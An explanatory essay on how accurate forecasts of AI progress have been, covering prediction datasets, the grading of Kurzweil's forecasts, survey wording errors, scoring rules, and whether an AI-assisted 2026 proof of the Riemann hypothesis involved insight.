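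Wu and colleagues altered real findings to create questions with the answer "no". One original question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without worsening its side effects. In the altered version, the drug did not strengthen the pain relief. GPT-5.4 got both wrong, answering "no" to the original and "yes" to the altered version.

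On advances that came after their training data ended, the models answered between 45.3 and 52.6 per cent of these yes-or-no questions correctly, about the same as chance. Always answering "no" would have been right 57 per cent of the time on the original questions. GPT-5.4 was much better at picking the method, choosing correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

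The yes-or-no result may not mainly measure foresight. GPT-5.4 did only about one percentage point better on advances from before its training data ended, which it could have read about. If a model scores 50 per cent even on past advances, the questions are probably testing whether it can tell a specific finding from a slightly altered one.

All six models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. This is partly because the test included only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so a model that reasonably expected some of them to take until 2030 could only err by predicting too late. A question about the future avoids this problem. In April 2026, when the best score on a version of OSWorld was 79.6 per cent, Wu and colleagues asked the models when it would reach 83 per cent. It did so in May, earlier than any of them had predicted.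 This was only one question, but people have also expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did.

Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. People answered 73 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5 per cent correctly. Many of the advances had already happened. Participants had to skip any they recognised, but some may have half-remembered the answer. GPT-4o was an old model by then, so the comparison reveals little about the best models.

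Contests on questions that nobody can yet answer are a fairer test. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat AI systems by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments. The forecasters still outperformed every individual system in May 2026, but the systems were steadily improving.

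## Why is the accuracy of AI forecasts hard to judge?

Most predictions about AI appeared in books, talks and interviews, so somebody has to find them, work out what they meant and decide whether they came true. Choices made at each step can change the verdict. Forecasting tournaments are easier to judge because their organisers write the questions and resolution criteria before anyone answers, then score everyone in the same way, but they have their own problems with wording and scoring.

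### Which predictions people collect

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 to 2012, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. If a forecaster had predicted only a partial AI, or only a superintelligent one, the paper used that date unchanged.

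The predicted dates for AI varied widely. Excluding dates after 2100, Armstrong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the data gave no sign that experts knew more than non-experts about when AI would arrive.

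That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and one was for "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala apparently took this column to show who was an expert, and they agree that this was a mistake. An expert who gave a reason, such as the growth of computing power, could therefore count as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and two others were counted as both experts and non-experts.

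AI Impacts had sorted the forecasters into four groups by what they did, and Armstrong worked out how far ahead each group had predicted AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is another name for human-level AI.)

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
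| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Different groups of forecasters give different dates for human-level AI, but this doesn't show that any group is more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to make a career of it, so AGI researchers may have been optimists before they learned anything about the subject. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this probably makes experts' dates too early. The groups are also small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2033 for 13 AGI researchers writing since 2000 and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers.

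AI Impacts had cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person and surveys that the original list counted as single predictions. Muehlhauser objects that these 65 are still not very diverse, because about 70 per cent came from three groups. By his count, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He lists another 29 as "other", which is probably a slip for 19, because the total should be 65 and the three groups' 46 predictions are 71 per cent of that.

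The eighteen futurists had discussed the subject with one another for years, so their predictions don't count as eighteen independent opinions. One of them had also co-founded MIRI, so the people searching for predictions may have collected the ones that were easiest for them to find. A search that began among machine-learning researchers might have produced quite different dates.

Some forecasts are also more likely than others to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others probably won't. Even when both sides of a disagreement publish their views, a list of predictions may include only one. The original list counted Kurzweil's side of his Turing test bet with Mitchell Kapor as a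 prediction, but not Kapor's.

AI Impacts estimates that such effects make published dates too early by less than a decade on average. It bases this on a rough comparison with surveys, about half of which gave later dates than similar people had given in public. The gap seems to have been wider in the early years. All six public predictions made before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, while the median answer in Michie's 1972 poll was fifty years. Anyone who knows only the famous early predictions will probably overestimate how optimistic the field was.

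A less obvious flaw in the comparison with failed predictions is that predictions with short timelines fail first. The failed ones should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the whole collection, even if people's habits never change. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the ten-year predictions have failed, along with two-thirds of the twenty-year ones and a third of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although only a third of all the predictions were.

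Armstrong and Sotala found that recent AI predictions looked like past predictions that had failed, and inferred that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that this resemblance instead suggests that recent predictions differ from older predictions as a whole. But when AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000, it found them fairly similar, so the evidence conflicts.

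### Who grades the predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for people to check his predictions, but the results depended heavily on who checked them.

| Year described | Graders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, first count | 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, second count | 127 of 147 predictions correct (86%) |
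| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% of judgements "true" or "weakly true" |
| 2019 | Thirty-four volunteers | About 24% of judgements "true" or "weakly true" |

Armstrong divided the text about 2009 into 172 statements for volunteers to assess. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people volunteered and nine took part, each working through the statements in a different random order. They made 531 judgements, of which 27 per cent were "true", 15 per cent "weakly true", 14 per cent "weakly false" and 32 per cent "false". They could not classify the rest. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so supplied nearly a third of the judgements, but giving every volunteer equal weight changes the results by only about one percentage point.

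Part of the disagreement is about how to count. Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the same book into 108, 147 or 172 predictions, and such choices can change the score. If a sentence makes three independent claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, grading them separately gives an average mark of 70 per cent, while requiring all three to be right gives an average of 34 per cent (0.7³).

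Another difficulty is deciding what a prediction means. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil the results* notes that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil and the volunteers who graded his predictions also treated near misses differently. Of the 102 predictions Kurzweil counted as successes, he called 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially" correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. The volunteers were lenient too, since they counted anything that had come true by 2011.

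These differences make it hard to say exactly how well Kurzweil did, but they probably don't explain a gap of about 50 percentage points. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions, as Brooks does every January. Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score because his businesses relied on his reputation as a forecaster. The volunteers had less at stake, but they knew whose predictions they were judging, and Armstrong had recruited them from two online forums whose members already had opinions about the future of technology.

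Armstrong and colleagues call 42 per cent impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific, but the percentage does not measure how hard the predictions were to get right. In the assessment Armstrong organised for 2019, the statement with the best marks was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong argued that this was far from certain in 1999, but most people would probably have agreed with it at the time. Half of the judgements were "false", and every grader chose "false" for five statements, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls.

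The date of grading can also change the verdict. Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely by 2019. Both predictions were false that year but came true for a while in 2020 because of the covid-19 pandemic. Armstrong had told the graders to judge 2019 only. Without that instruction, Kurzweil might have got credit for the effects of a pandemic he had not foreseen.

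### What the question asked

Careful researchers can also misreport a forecast after collecting it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel gave a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

The institute had asked for a share of votes, not that probability. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) reproduces the question. It describes slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asks "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each as the best match at the end of 2030. An expected share of votes can differ from the probability of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate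 will win.

The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose an expert really believes that there is a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but thinks the panel could misjudge what happened. The right answer then depends on the question:

| Question | What the expert expects of the panel | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
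| Will progress be rapid? | Irrelevant | 23% |
| Will "rapid" be the panel's most common choice? | A 90% chance if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 85% of members if progress is rapid, 20% if it isn't | 35% |

The third answer is the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities: 0.23 × 85 + 0.77 × 20 ≈ 35. This is the right answer because the institute scores answers by squared error. If it used absolute error, the expert should answer 20 per cent, the more likely of the two shares.

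An expert with these expectations who answered 23 per cent would believe that the chance of rapid progress was only about 5 per cent. The panel's members may have had other expectations, so the reported figure reveals little about how likely they thought rapid progress was.

Many participants may not have answered the question as written. The question and its descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it. If some people gave a probability and others gave a share of votes, no later calculation can separate the two kinds of answer.

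The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report but defended the question, because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. That is an advantage, but titotal replies that you can't use a single number to tell what someone believes about AI apart from what they believe about the panel. The suggested remedy is to ask directly for the probability of rapid progress, then add a scorable question about the panel. By spring 2026, the institute was also asking panellists when they expected the rapid scenario.

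Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario was ambitious, as it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Anyone who expected less had to choose "slow" anyway, and seeing such a scenario described as slow may have led people to expect more. The institute and titotal agree that the error affected one of 18 questions and did not overturn the report's main findings. But that question was the most directly about how fast AI would progress overall, so readers were especially likely to quote it.

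A summary can mislead even when the full report is accurate. In 2026, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post about a later LEAP survey had left out qualifications that were in the full report. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people describe their views.

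### Forecasts more than ten years ahead

In 2019 Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, in AI or any other subject. The review, for Open Philanthropy, concluded that it was difficult to learn much from past attempts. It lists seven obstacles:

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Vague wording | A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 does not say whether a chess program would count |
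| No reliable record of the outcome | A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one started at age 15 |
| No stated confidence | Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50 per cent confidence and a bad one for someone who claimed 90 |
| No baseline | Anyone could predict that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years |
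| Weak incentives | The people behind even the best-known long-range studies seem never to have checked their forecasts |
| Unknown causes of success | If forecasters choose their own methods, we can't tell whether a good score came from the method or the person |
| Doubtful relevance | Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting skill, looked only one to six months ahead |

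Success at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-term forecasting. This is a particular problem for AI, because people often rely on superforecasters' opinions about the distant future. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that short-term forecasters learn that things usually change more slowly than people expect. Assuming slow change helps them win tournaments about the next six months but may be wrong for the next twenty years, and nobody gets enough feedback on twenty-year forecasts to find out.

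Some long-range results have appeared since Muehlhauser's review. Sempere cites a 2023 study in which experts forecast slow-moving aspects of world politics 25 years ahead and had a Brier score of 0.07, where lower is better. That score doesn't by itself show skill, because if an event happens 7.5 per cent of the time, someone who knows only that rate and forecasts 7.5 per cent every time will also score about 0.07.

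A forecast can also change the outcome. If forecasters give a high probability of some disaster and this persuades people to prevent it, the forecast will score badly even though it was useful. Asking for the probability "if nobody takes any precautions" avoids this problem, but if people do take precautions, nobody can say what would have happened without them.

### Hindsight and changing standards

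Once people know what happened, they tend to think it was predictable all along, and they may misremember what they predicted themselves, as Minsky perhaps did. To reduce this hindsight bias, graders of Kurzweil's predictions were told to judge whether each one would have been useful to someone planning in 1999, rather than whether it looked impressive afterwards. This probably helps, but nobody can fully imagine not knowing about smartphones. Muehlhauser acknowledges the same difficulty in judging Dreyfus's 1965 report, which he read already knowing how the next fifty years of AI turned out.

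People also change their minds about what counts as intelligence. The first AI researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior", according to a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes. Few people believed this after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because the program could only play chess.

AI researchers often complain that critics move the goalposts in this way. Sometimes they do, but people had also learned that chess requires much less general intelligence than they had assumed. Whether a forecast came true is a separate question from whether the achievement brought human-level AI closer. Simon and Newell's forecast of a computer chess champion came true in 1997, thirty years late, regardless of what people later thought of chess.

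Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to judge because they rarely set a clear standard. Sempere quotes a colleague who knows of at least five definitions of human-level AI in use. In late 2026, language models can prove major theorems but no robot can do all the work of a plumber, so someone who predicted human-level AI by 2026 was right under some definitions and wrong under others.

Even measurements that sound objective have this problem. Suppose someone forecasts the share of restaurant work that machines will do. A company may open a new kind of restaurant, with a menu designed for machines, instead of automating an existing one. Sempere compares this to portable music players, which gave people another way to listen to music without automating concert halls. A grader would have to decide whether the new restaurant counts as automation, which the forecaster probably never considered.

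### Outcomes that share a cause

A long list of failed forecasts may contain only one mistake. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent to the scores that language models went on to reach on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. If the three results had been independent, the chance of all three would have been:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 ≈ 0.0013, or about 1 in 740

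This would be strong evidence that the superforecasters' probabilities were badly wrong if the three results were independent, but better language models raised all three scores. If the scores had always risen and fallen together, the chance of all three surprises could have been as high as 7.2 per cent, the smallest of the three probabilities. That would be only weak evidence against the forecasts. The actual strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two cases, and the Forecasting Research Institute's results can't show exactly where.

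Several correct forecasts may reflect only one correct guess. Someone who guessed in 2021 that language models would improve quickly could have been right about exams, essays and programming, and would have looked like an expert on all three. A standard formula gives how much this overlap reduces the evidence. If the errors on *n* questions have an average correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as the average from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.2, 40 questions are worth about 4.5 independent ones.

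### Why ruling out breakthroughs can win

Scores can also be misleading when the events that matter most are rare. Suppose a tournament asks about 100 surprising advances in AI, and five of them happen. One forecaster says 2 per cent every time and another says 20 per cent every time. Their Brier scores are:

Always 2 per cent: (5 × 0.98² + 95 × 0.02²) / 100 ≈ 0.048

Always 20 per cent: (5 × 0.80² + 95 × 0.20²) / 100 = 0.070

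The forecaster who gave every breakthrough a very low probability wins with the lower score. Someone who said 0 per cent every time would score 0.050 and also beat the second forecaster, even though five of the events they called impossible happened.

The forecaster who said 2 per cent rightly gets the better Brier score, because 2 per cent is closer than 20 to the true rate of 5. But neither forecaster had any idea which five advances would happen. Someone who gave those five a 60 per cent chance and the others 5 per cent would have scored about 0.010.

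The forecaster with the better score doesn't necessarily give better advice either. Suppose it costs $1 million to prepare for each advance and $40 million to be caught unprepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the advance is above 2.5 per cent. A government that trusted the first forecaster would never prepare, and would lose $200 million on the five advances. It would save $100 million by trusting the second forecaster, who had the worse score, and preparing for all 100 at a cost of $100 million.

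The ranking also depends on how many of the advances happen. The two forecasters would tie if 11 did. If a single new method produced 30 of them, the second forecaster would do better, scoring 0.220 to the first's 0.288. A tournament held while progress is slow can therefore rank highest the forecasters who will do worst when progress speeds up.

Sempere describes how forecasters who underestimate the risk of a catastrophe can look more accurate for years. If a catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, there is an 82 per cent chance that it will not happen in the next ten years. Until it does, forecasters who say almost zero will have a better record than those who correctly say 2 per cent. After the worst catastrophes, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts.

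### What better practice would require

Researchers can avoid several of these problems by collecting forecasts before the outcome is known. They should put the same question to everyone in a defined group, so that people who expect nothing to happen count as much as those who expect a breakthrough. They should also ask for probabilities, choose the baselines and scoring rule in advance, and print the exact question beside any result they publish. If LEAP's report had printed the question beside its result, readers could have seen at once that 23 per cent was a share of votes.

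The criteria also need to include a source for the outcome and a rule for what happens if that source changes. The AI Digest's survey of benchmark forecasts for 2025 came close to this standard, with fixed dates and published reasons for each resolution. Even so, Epoch AI had to raise the final score on the OSWorld benchmark from 66.3 to 72.6 per cent after publishing its analysis. The correction meant that the median respondent had predicted 74 per cent of the actual improvement rather than 85 per cent.

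To judge forecasts about a vague idea such as human-level AI, researchers should ask several overlapping questions, each with its own definition, so that the verdict doesn't depend on one choice of words. They should group questions that share a cause and report how forecasters did on each group and overall. They should separately report how well forecasters distinguished the breakthroughs that happened from those that didn't.

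Old predictions need independent graders who don't know who made the predictions, preferably several for each one. One reader of Armstrong's assessments proposed giving some graders the opposite of each prediction. If 60 per cent of one group accept that a technology is widespread and 60 per cent of another group accept that it isn't, the graders are too generous and would have given anyone's predictions good scores.

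Long-range forecasts still take years to check. Muehlhauser's ideal is a series of experiments that test different forecasting methods on many kinds of long-range question. Assigning the methods at random would show which ones improved accuracy. An experiment that began today would produce its first ten-year results in December 2036.

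## What do past failures say about the approaches in use now?

Anyone who has to make decisions about AI before 2036 can't wait for such experiments, so people often argue from history that language models will probably stall. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the past failures had a lot in common with one another and less in common with language models. It relies on the fact that hand-written translation rules, the General Problem Solver, SHRDLU and expert systems all impressed people, as language models have, and then stalled. Dreyfus argued in much the same way in 1965, and he was right about the programs of his day.

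### Counting the failures

Approaches to AI become past approaches mainly by stalling. If rule-based translation had kept improving, for example, people would still be using it. It would therefore be roughly true that all the earlier approaches stalled even if the current one were about to succeed completely.

The list also contains fewer separate failures than it seems to. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If we count translation rules, the General Problem Solver, SHRDLU, expert systems, the Fifth Generation and Cyc as six failures in six attempts, the chance that the next approach fails is 7/8, or 88 per cent.

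But all six relied on knowledge or rules that people wrote by hand. If we count them as one failed approach, and neural networks as one that stalled twice and then worked, the rule gives 2/4, or 50 per cent, which is the same as it gives with no cases at all. The six projects didn't fail for exactly the same reasons, so they probably count as more than one case, but they count as far fewer than six.

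### Choosing what to compare

The answer also depends on which past approaches we compare today's with. AI approaches in general have often failed, but large neural networks trained since 2012 have had many successes, including in image recognition, translation and go. Someone who already has an opinion about language models can easily pick the comparison that supports it.

Sceptics can be misled in this way as badly as optimists. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and was dismayed to find them preoccupied with AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he describes the rules of thumb that led him to dismiss them. He assumed that if AI were going to be so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He also distrusted anything that sounded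 like futurism.

Matthews still thinks, correctly, that futurists have a poor record in general, but he now gives much more weight to the particular people who took AI seriously a decade ago. He admits that this is a "blunt heuristic". These people are another reference class, which he chose after seeing that they were right. He also works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds many of them.

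A better way to choose is to ask why the earlier approaches stalled and whether the same causes are present now.

| Cause of earlier stalls | Language models in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People had to write down the knowledge | Mostly gone. Training extracts it from text, though people still design many training tasks |
| The number of possibilities outgrew the search | Much less serious. Models are good at picking promising lines, at least in mathematics and programming |
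| Programs failed abruptly outside their subject | Partly present. Models cover almost every subject but still make confident mistakes |
| Computers and datasets were too small | Not at present, but developers have already used much of the good text on the public web |
| Funders lost patience | Possible, since the largest models cost a great deal to train and run |

The biggest cause of expert systems stalling was that people had to write down all their knowledge by hand, and that need has largely gone. The last two causes could return, but they would stop a sound approach as easily as a bad one.

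### What separates a sound approach from a dead end

An impressive demonstration is weak evidence that an approach will reach its goal, because approaches that fail often produce impressive demonstrations too. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of success after a demonstration are the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the probability of seeing the demonstration if the approach will succeed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the approach will fail. When the two probabilities are close, the demonstration barely changes the odds.

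| Evidence | Probability if the approach will reach its goal | Probability if it won't | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 20% |
| An impressive early demonstration | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Then steady gains over repeated enlargements | 80% | 10% | 75% |

The odds start at 1 to 4. The demonstration multiplies them by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 3 to 8, or 27 per cent. If people then enlarge the system several times and see steady gains, the odds rise by a factor of 80/10, or 8, which gives 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. If they don't see steady gains, the factor is 20/90, and the chance falls from 27 per cent to about 8 per cent.

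The result depends heavily on how often dead ends improve steadily for a while. If 40 per cent of dead ends did so instead of 10 per cent, the final figure would be only 43 per cent. We have too few independent cases to know the true rate.

Still, the example suggests two warning signs to look for. R1 kept growing, but by 1987 an observer could have seen that each enlargement required more skilled labour and produced no new abilities outside configuring computers.

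Larger language models, by contrast, improved at arithmetic, translation, programming and planning at the same time, although nobody had written rules for any of these tasks. Many of the mistakes that critics published disappeared in the next model. This is much closer to what we would expect from a sound approach.

The comparison is complicated because developers got these gains partly by making the models bigger, but also by training them on people's ratings of their answers and then training them to reason at length before answering. Someone could argue that these new methods rescued a failing one, though all of them still adjust the connection strengths of a large neural network. The comparison also depends on the goal, since steady gains in mathematics are strong evidence that a model will get better at mathematics but much weaker evidence that it will be able to run a small business.

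It also matters whether an approach failed a test or could not yet be tested, as was true of large neural networks in 1975. In the example, someone who recognised the difference would have stayed at 27 per cent, while someone who treated the lack of progress as a failed test would have dropped to 8 per cent.

### Do language models lack something essential?

Some researchers think language models will stall because they lack an ability that more training can't provide. The one people mention most often is continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends.

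The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this case in a June 2025 essay. A new employee isn't much use at first but improves over several months by noticing mistakes and learning how the business works. A language model's connection strengths normally stay fixed once its developer releases it. The model can use what a user tells it during a session, but afterwards it has only the notes somebody saved. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away after the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were.

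Ilya Sutskever, who co-created AlexNet, argued in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He said models generalise dramatically worse than people, and he didn't believe making them a hundred times bigger would transform everything.

Scott Alexander disagrees in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He thinks the best way to forecast AI progress is to extend the current trend, because larger language models still produce better results. While that remains true, AI companies have little reason to risk their money on something else. If it stops being true, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the alternatives they already know about, and then progress to continue from where language models left off.

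He also argues that needing a new approach wouldn't mean a long wait. By his account, Yann LeCun expects human-level AI to come from deep learning but not from language models, and Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. (Marcus said much the same several years ago, when he answered "Probably so" to the title question of *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*) Even if one of them is right, the necessary idea could arrive soon.

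Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. His figures match a formula in which the chance of lasting at least another *s* years is *t*/(*t* + *s*). This is 50 per cent when *s* equals *t*, and 75 per cent when *s* is a third of *t*. Google researchers designed the transformer nine years ago, so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the periods are sixteen years and about five.

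The rule is very rough. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between the multilayer perceptron, which he dates to 1967, and deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, the rule would have given an even chance of the next landmark by 1985 and about a 21 per cent chance (9/43) of a wait until 2010 or later. The long gap doesn't refute the rule, but it shows that the wait can be much longer than the median.

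Alexander's claim about a few months of confusion is the weakest part of his case. Researchers knew about multilayer neural networks in the 1990s but needed about twenty years to make them work really well. He could fairly answer that they were waiting for data and computing power, which AI companies now have. But nobody knows whether continual learning also needs something that is missing.

The two sides disagree less about dates than about methods. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do in any office work, a date well within the range Alexander considers plausible. Patel is right that current models lack this ability, but that hasn't yet stopped progress on the tasks METR measures, some of which take skilled people more than a day. The lack should matter more in jobs where people improve over months. If models that keep notes still fail to improve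 at such jobs, even as they get better at everything else, that will be good evidence for Patel's view.

### Effort and insight

Whether more of the same will be enough depends on whether the remaining work is what Armstrong and colleagues call grind or what they call insight. Grind means applying work and resources to a problem with confidence that they will solve it. People can often predict how long this takes. Project managers do it quite well for projects they aren't working on themselves, and the efforts of many engineers average out to the steady growth described by Moore's law. Insight means finding a new and unexpected idea, which is much harder to predict. Armstrong and colleagues regard the difference between grind and insight as one of degree.

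Most forecasts based on Moore's law assume that building AI takes only sustained work, without new insights. Armstrong and colleagues thought few forecasters had argued this convincingly. One exception was the plan to scan and simulate a human brain, which sets out the work required.

Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. They wrote that if building AI were that hard, forecasts of the date would be much less reliable.

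Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a known formula by much more than √*x*. For example, there are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula would be off by not much more than a million.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers certified it the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after checking that the theorem it stated was the Riemann hypothesis and that several independently written programs accepted the proof. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized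 Riemann Hypothesis*.

Armstrong and colleagues were right that the date would be hard to predict. Metaculus forecasters expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035 just before the proof was announced, and in the 2040s as recently as July, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The mathematician Terence Tao said in October that the problem was beyond current AI. He thought people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, according to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*.

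One forecast did better. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) recalls being asked in September 2025 whether a person or an AI would solve the problem. He said he would bet on AI, but gave no date.

Forecasters may then have overreacted. Before the proof, prices on a betting market implied a 5 per cent chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028. Within a week, the figure had risen to more than 50 per cent. Mowshowitz thought 5 per cent was too low but the jump was too big.

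### Did the proof require insight?

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, thinks Claude's approach resembles Deep Blue's. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching an enormous tree of possible arguments, and a model trained on every field of mathematics can search more widely than a person. Zador compared five proofs written in Lean. The Riemann proof drew on the most fields, 12 out of 35, and had the highest share of links between steps in different fields, 29 per cent. He is not a mathematician and assigned steps to fields automatically, partly from file names, so the figures are rough.

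Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, sounds much more like insight. Mathematicians had already used Sergei Stepanov's method to prove a similar theorem about finite number systems. The method constructs a function with a repeated zero at every solution of an equation. Such a function can have only a limited number of zeros, which limits the number of solutions. But whole numbers seemed to have nothing like a repeated zero.

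Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, one of which was itself new. This led him and Claude to look to operations called theta lifts for a substitute for repeated zeros. For a sum of length *X*, Claude proposed a chain of √*X* theta lifts, which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Mathematicians would almost certainly have called this an insight if a person had thought of it. Zador reports that mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in the proof. But Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and Zador's map suggests that Claude and Alpöge found new connections. A blind search would not have found them, because of the combinatorial explosion.

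De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the proof gives people no insight or understanding. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), made a related point: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." This complaint is reasonable, but it concerns what readers learn from the proof. Armstrong and colleagues were asking what it takes to reach a goal, and someone can find an unexpected idea without being able to explain it well.

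The distinction therefore still holds, but grind can now produce insight, because a company can run a model on thousands of open problems and pay for more attempts. Häggström recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day in October. Nobody could have predicted which problems the model would solve, but with so many attempts a company can start to predict roughly how many.

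This also changes what the need for new insights implies about when human-level AI will arrive. In 2014 that need was mostly a reason to expect delay. Now AI may help find the missing ideas, so the date is still uncertain but could also be earlier than people expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and has long warned about advanced AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. This seems plausible, but progress would probably be slower than in mathematics. Computers took about five hours to check the short version of the proof, while testing a new way to train a large model can take months and many chips.

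### Would the trend have survived a different history?

The argument from past stalls and the argument from steady gains both extend a pattern into the future. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing such patterns by imagining that history had gone differently in some plausible way and checking whether the pattern would still have held. They call this test counterfactual resiliency. LessWrong's *counterfactual resiliency* describes two ways a pattern can fail it: the outcome changes while the facts that go into the forecast stay the same, or those facts change enough to give a different forecast while the outcome stays the same.

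The economist Robin Hanson used the timing of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to predict when the next one would come. But a different climate could have delayed farming, and industry might have started later if Europe had had little coal. His forecast would then change for reasons that have little to do with AI. Moore's law holds up better under different histories, because it continued through several changes in technology and would probably have survived without any one of them. Considering different histories also suggested a hidden assumption, that Moore's law may need a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind.

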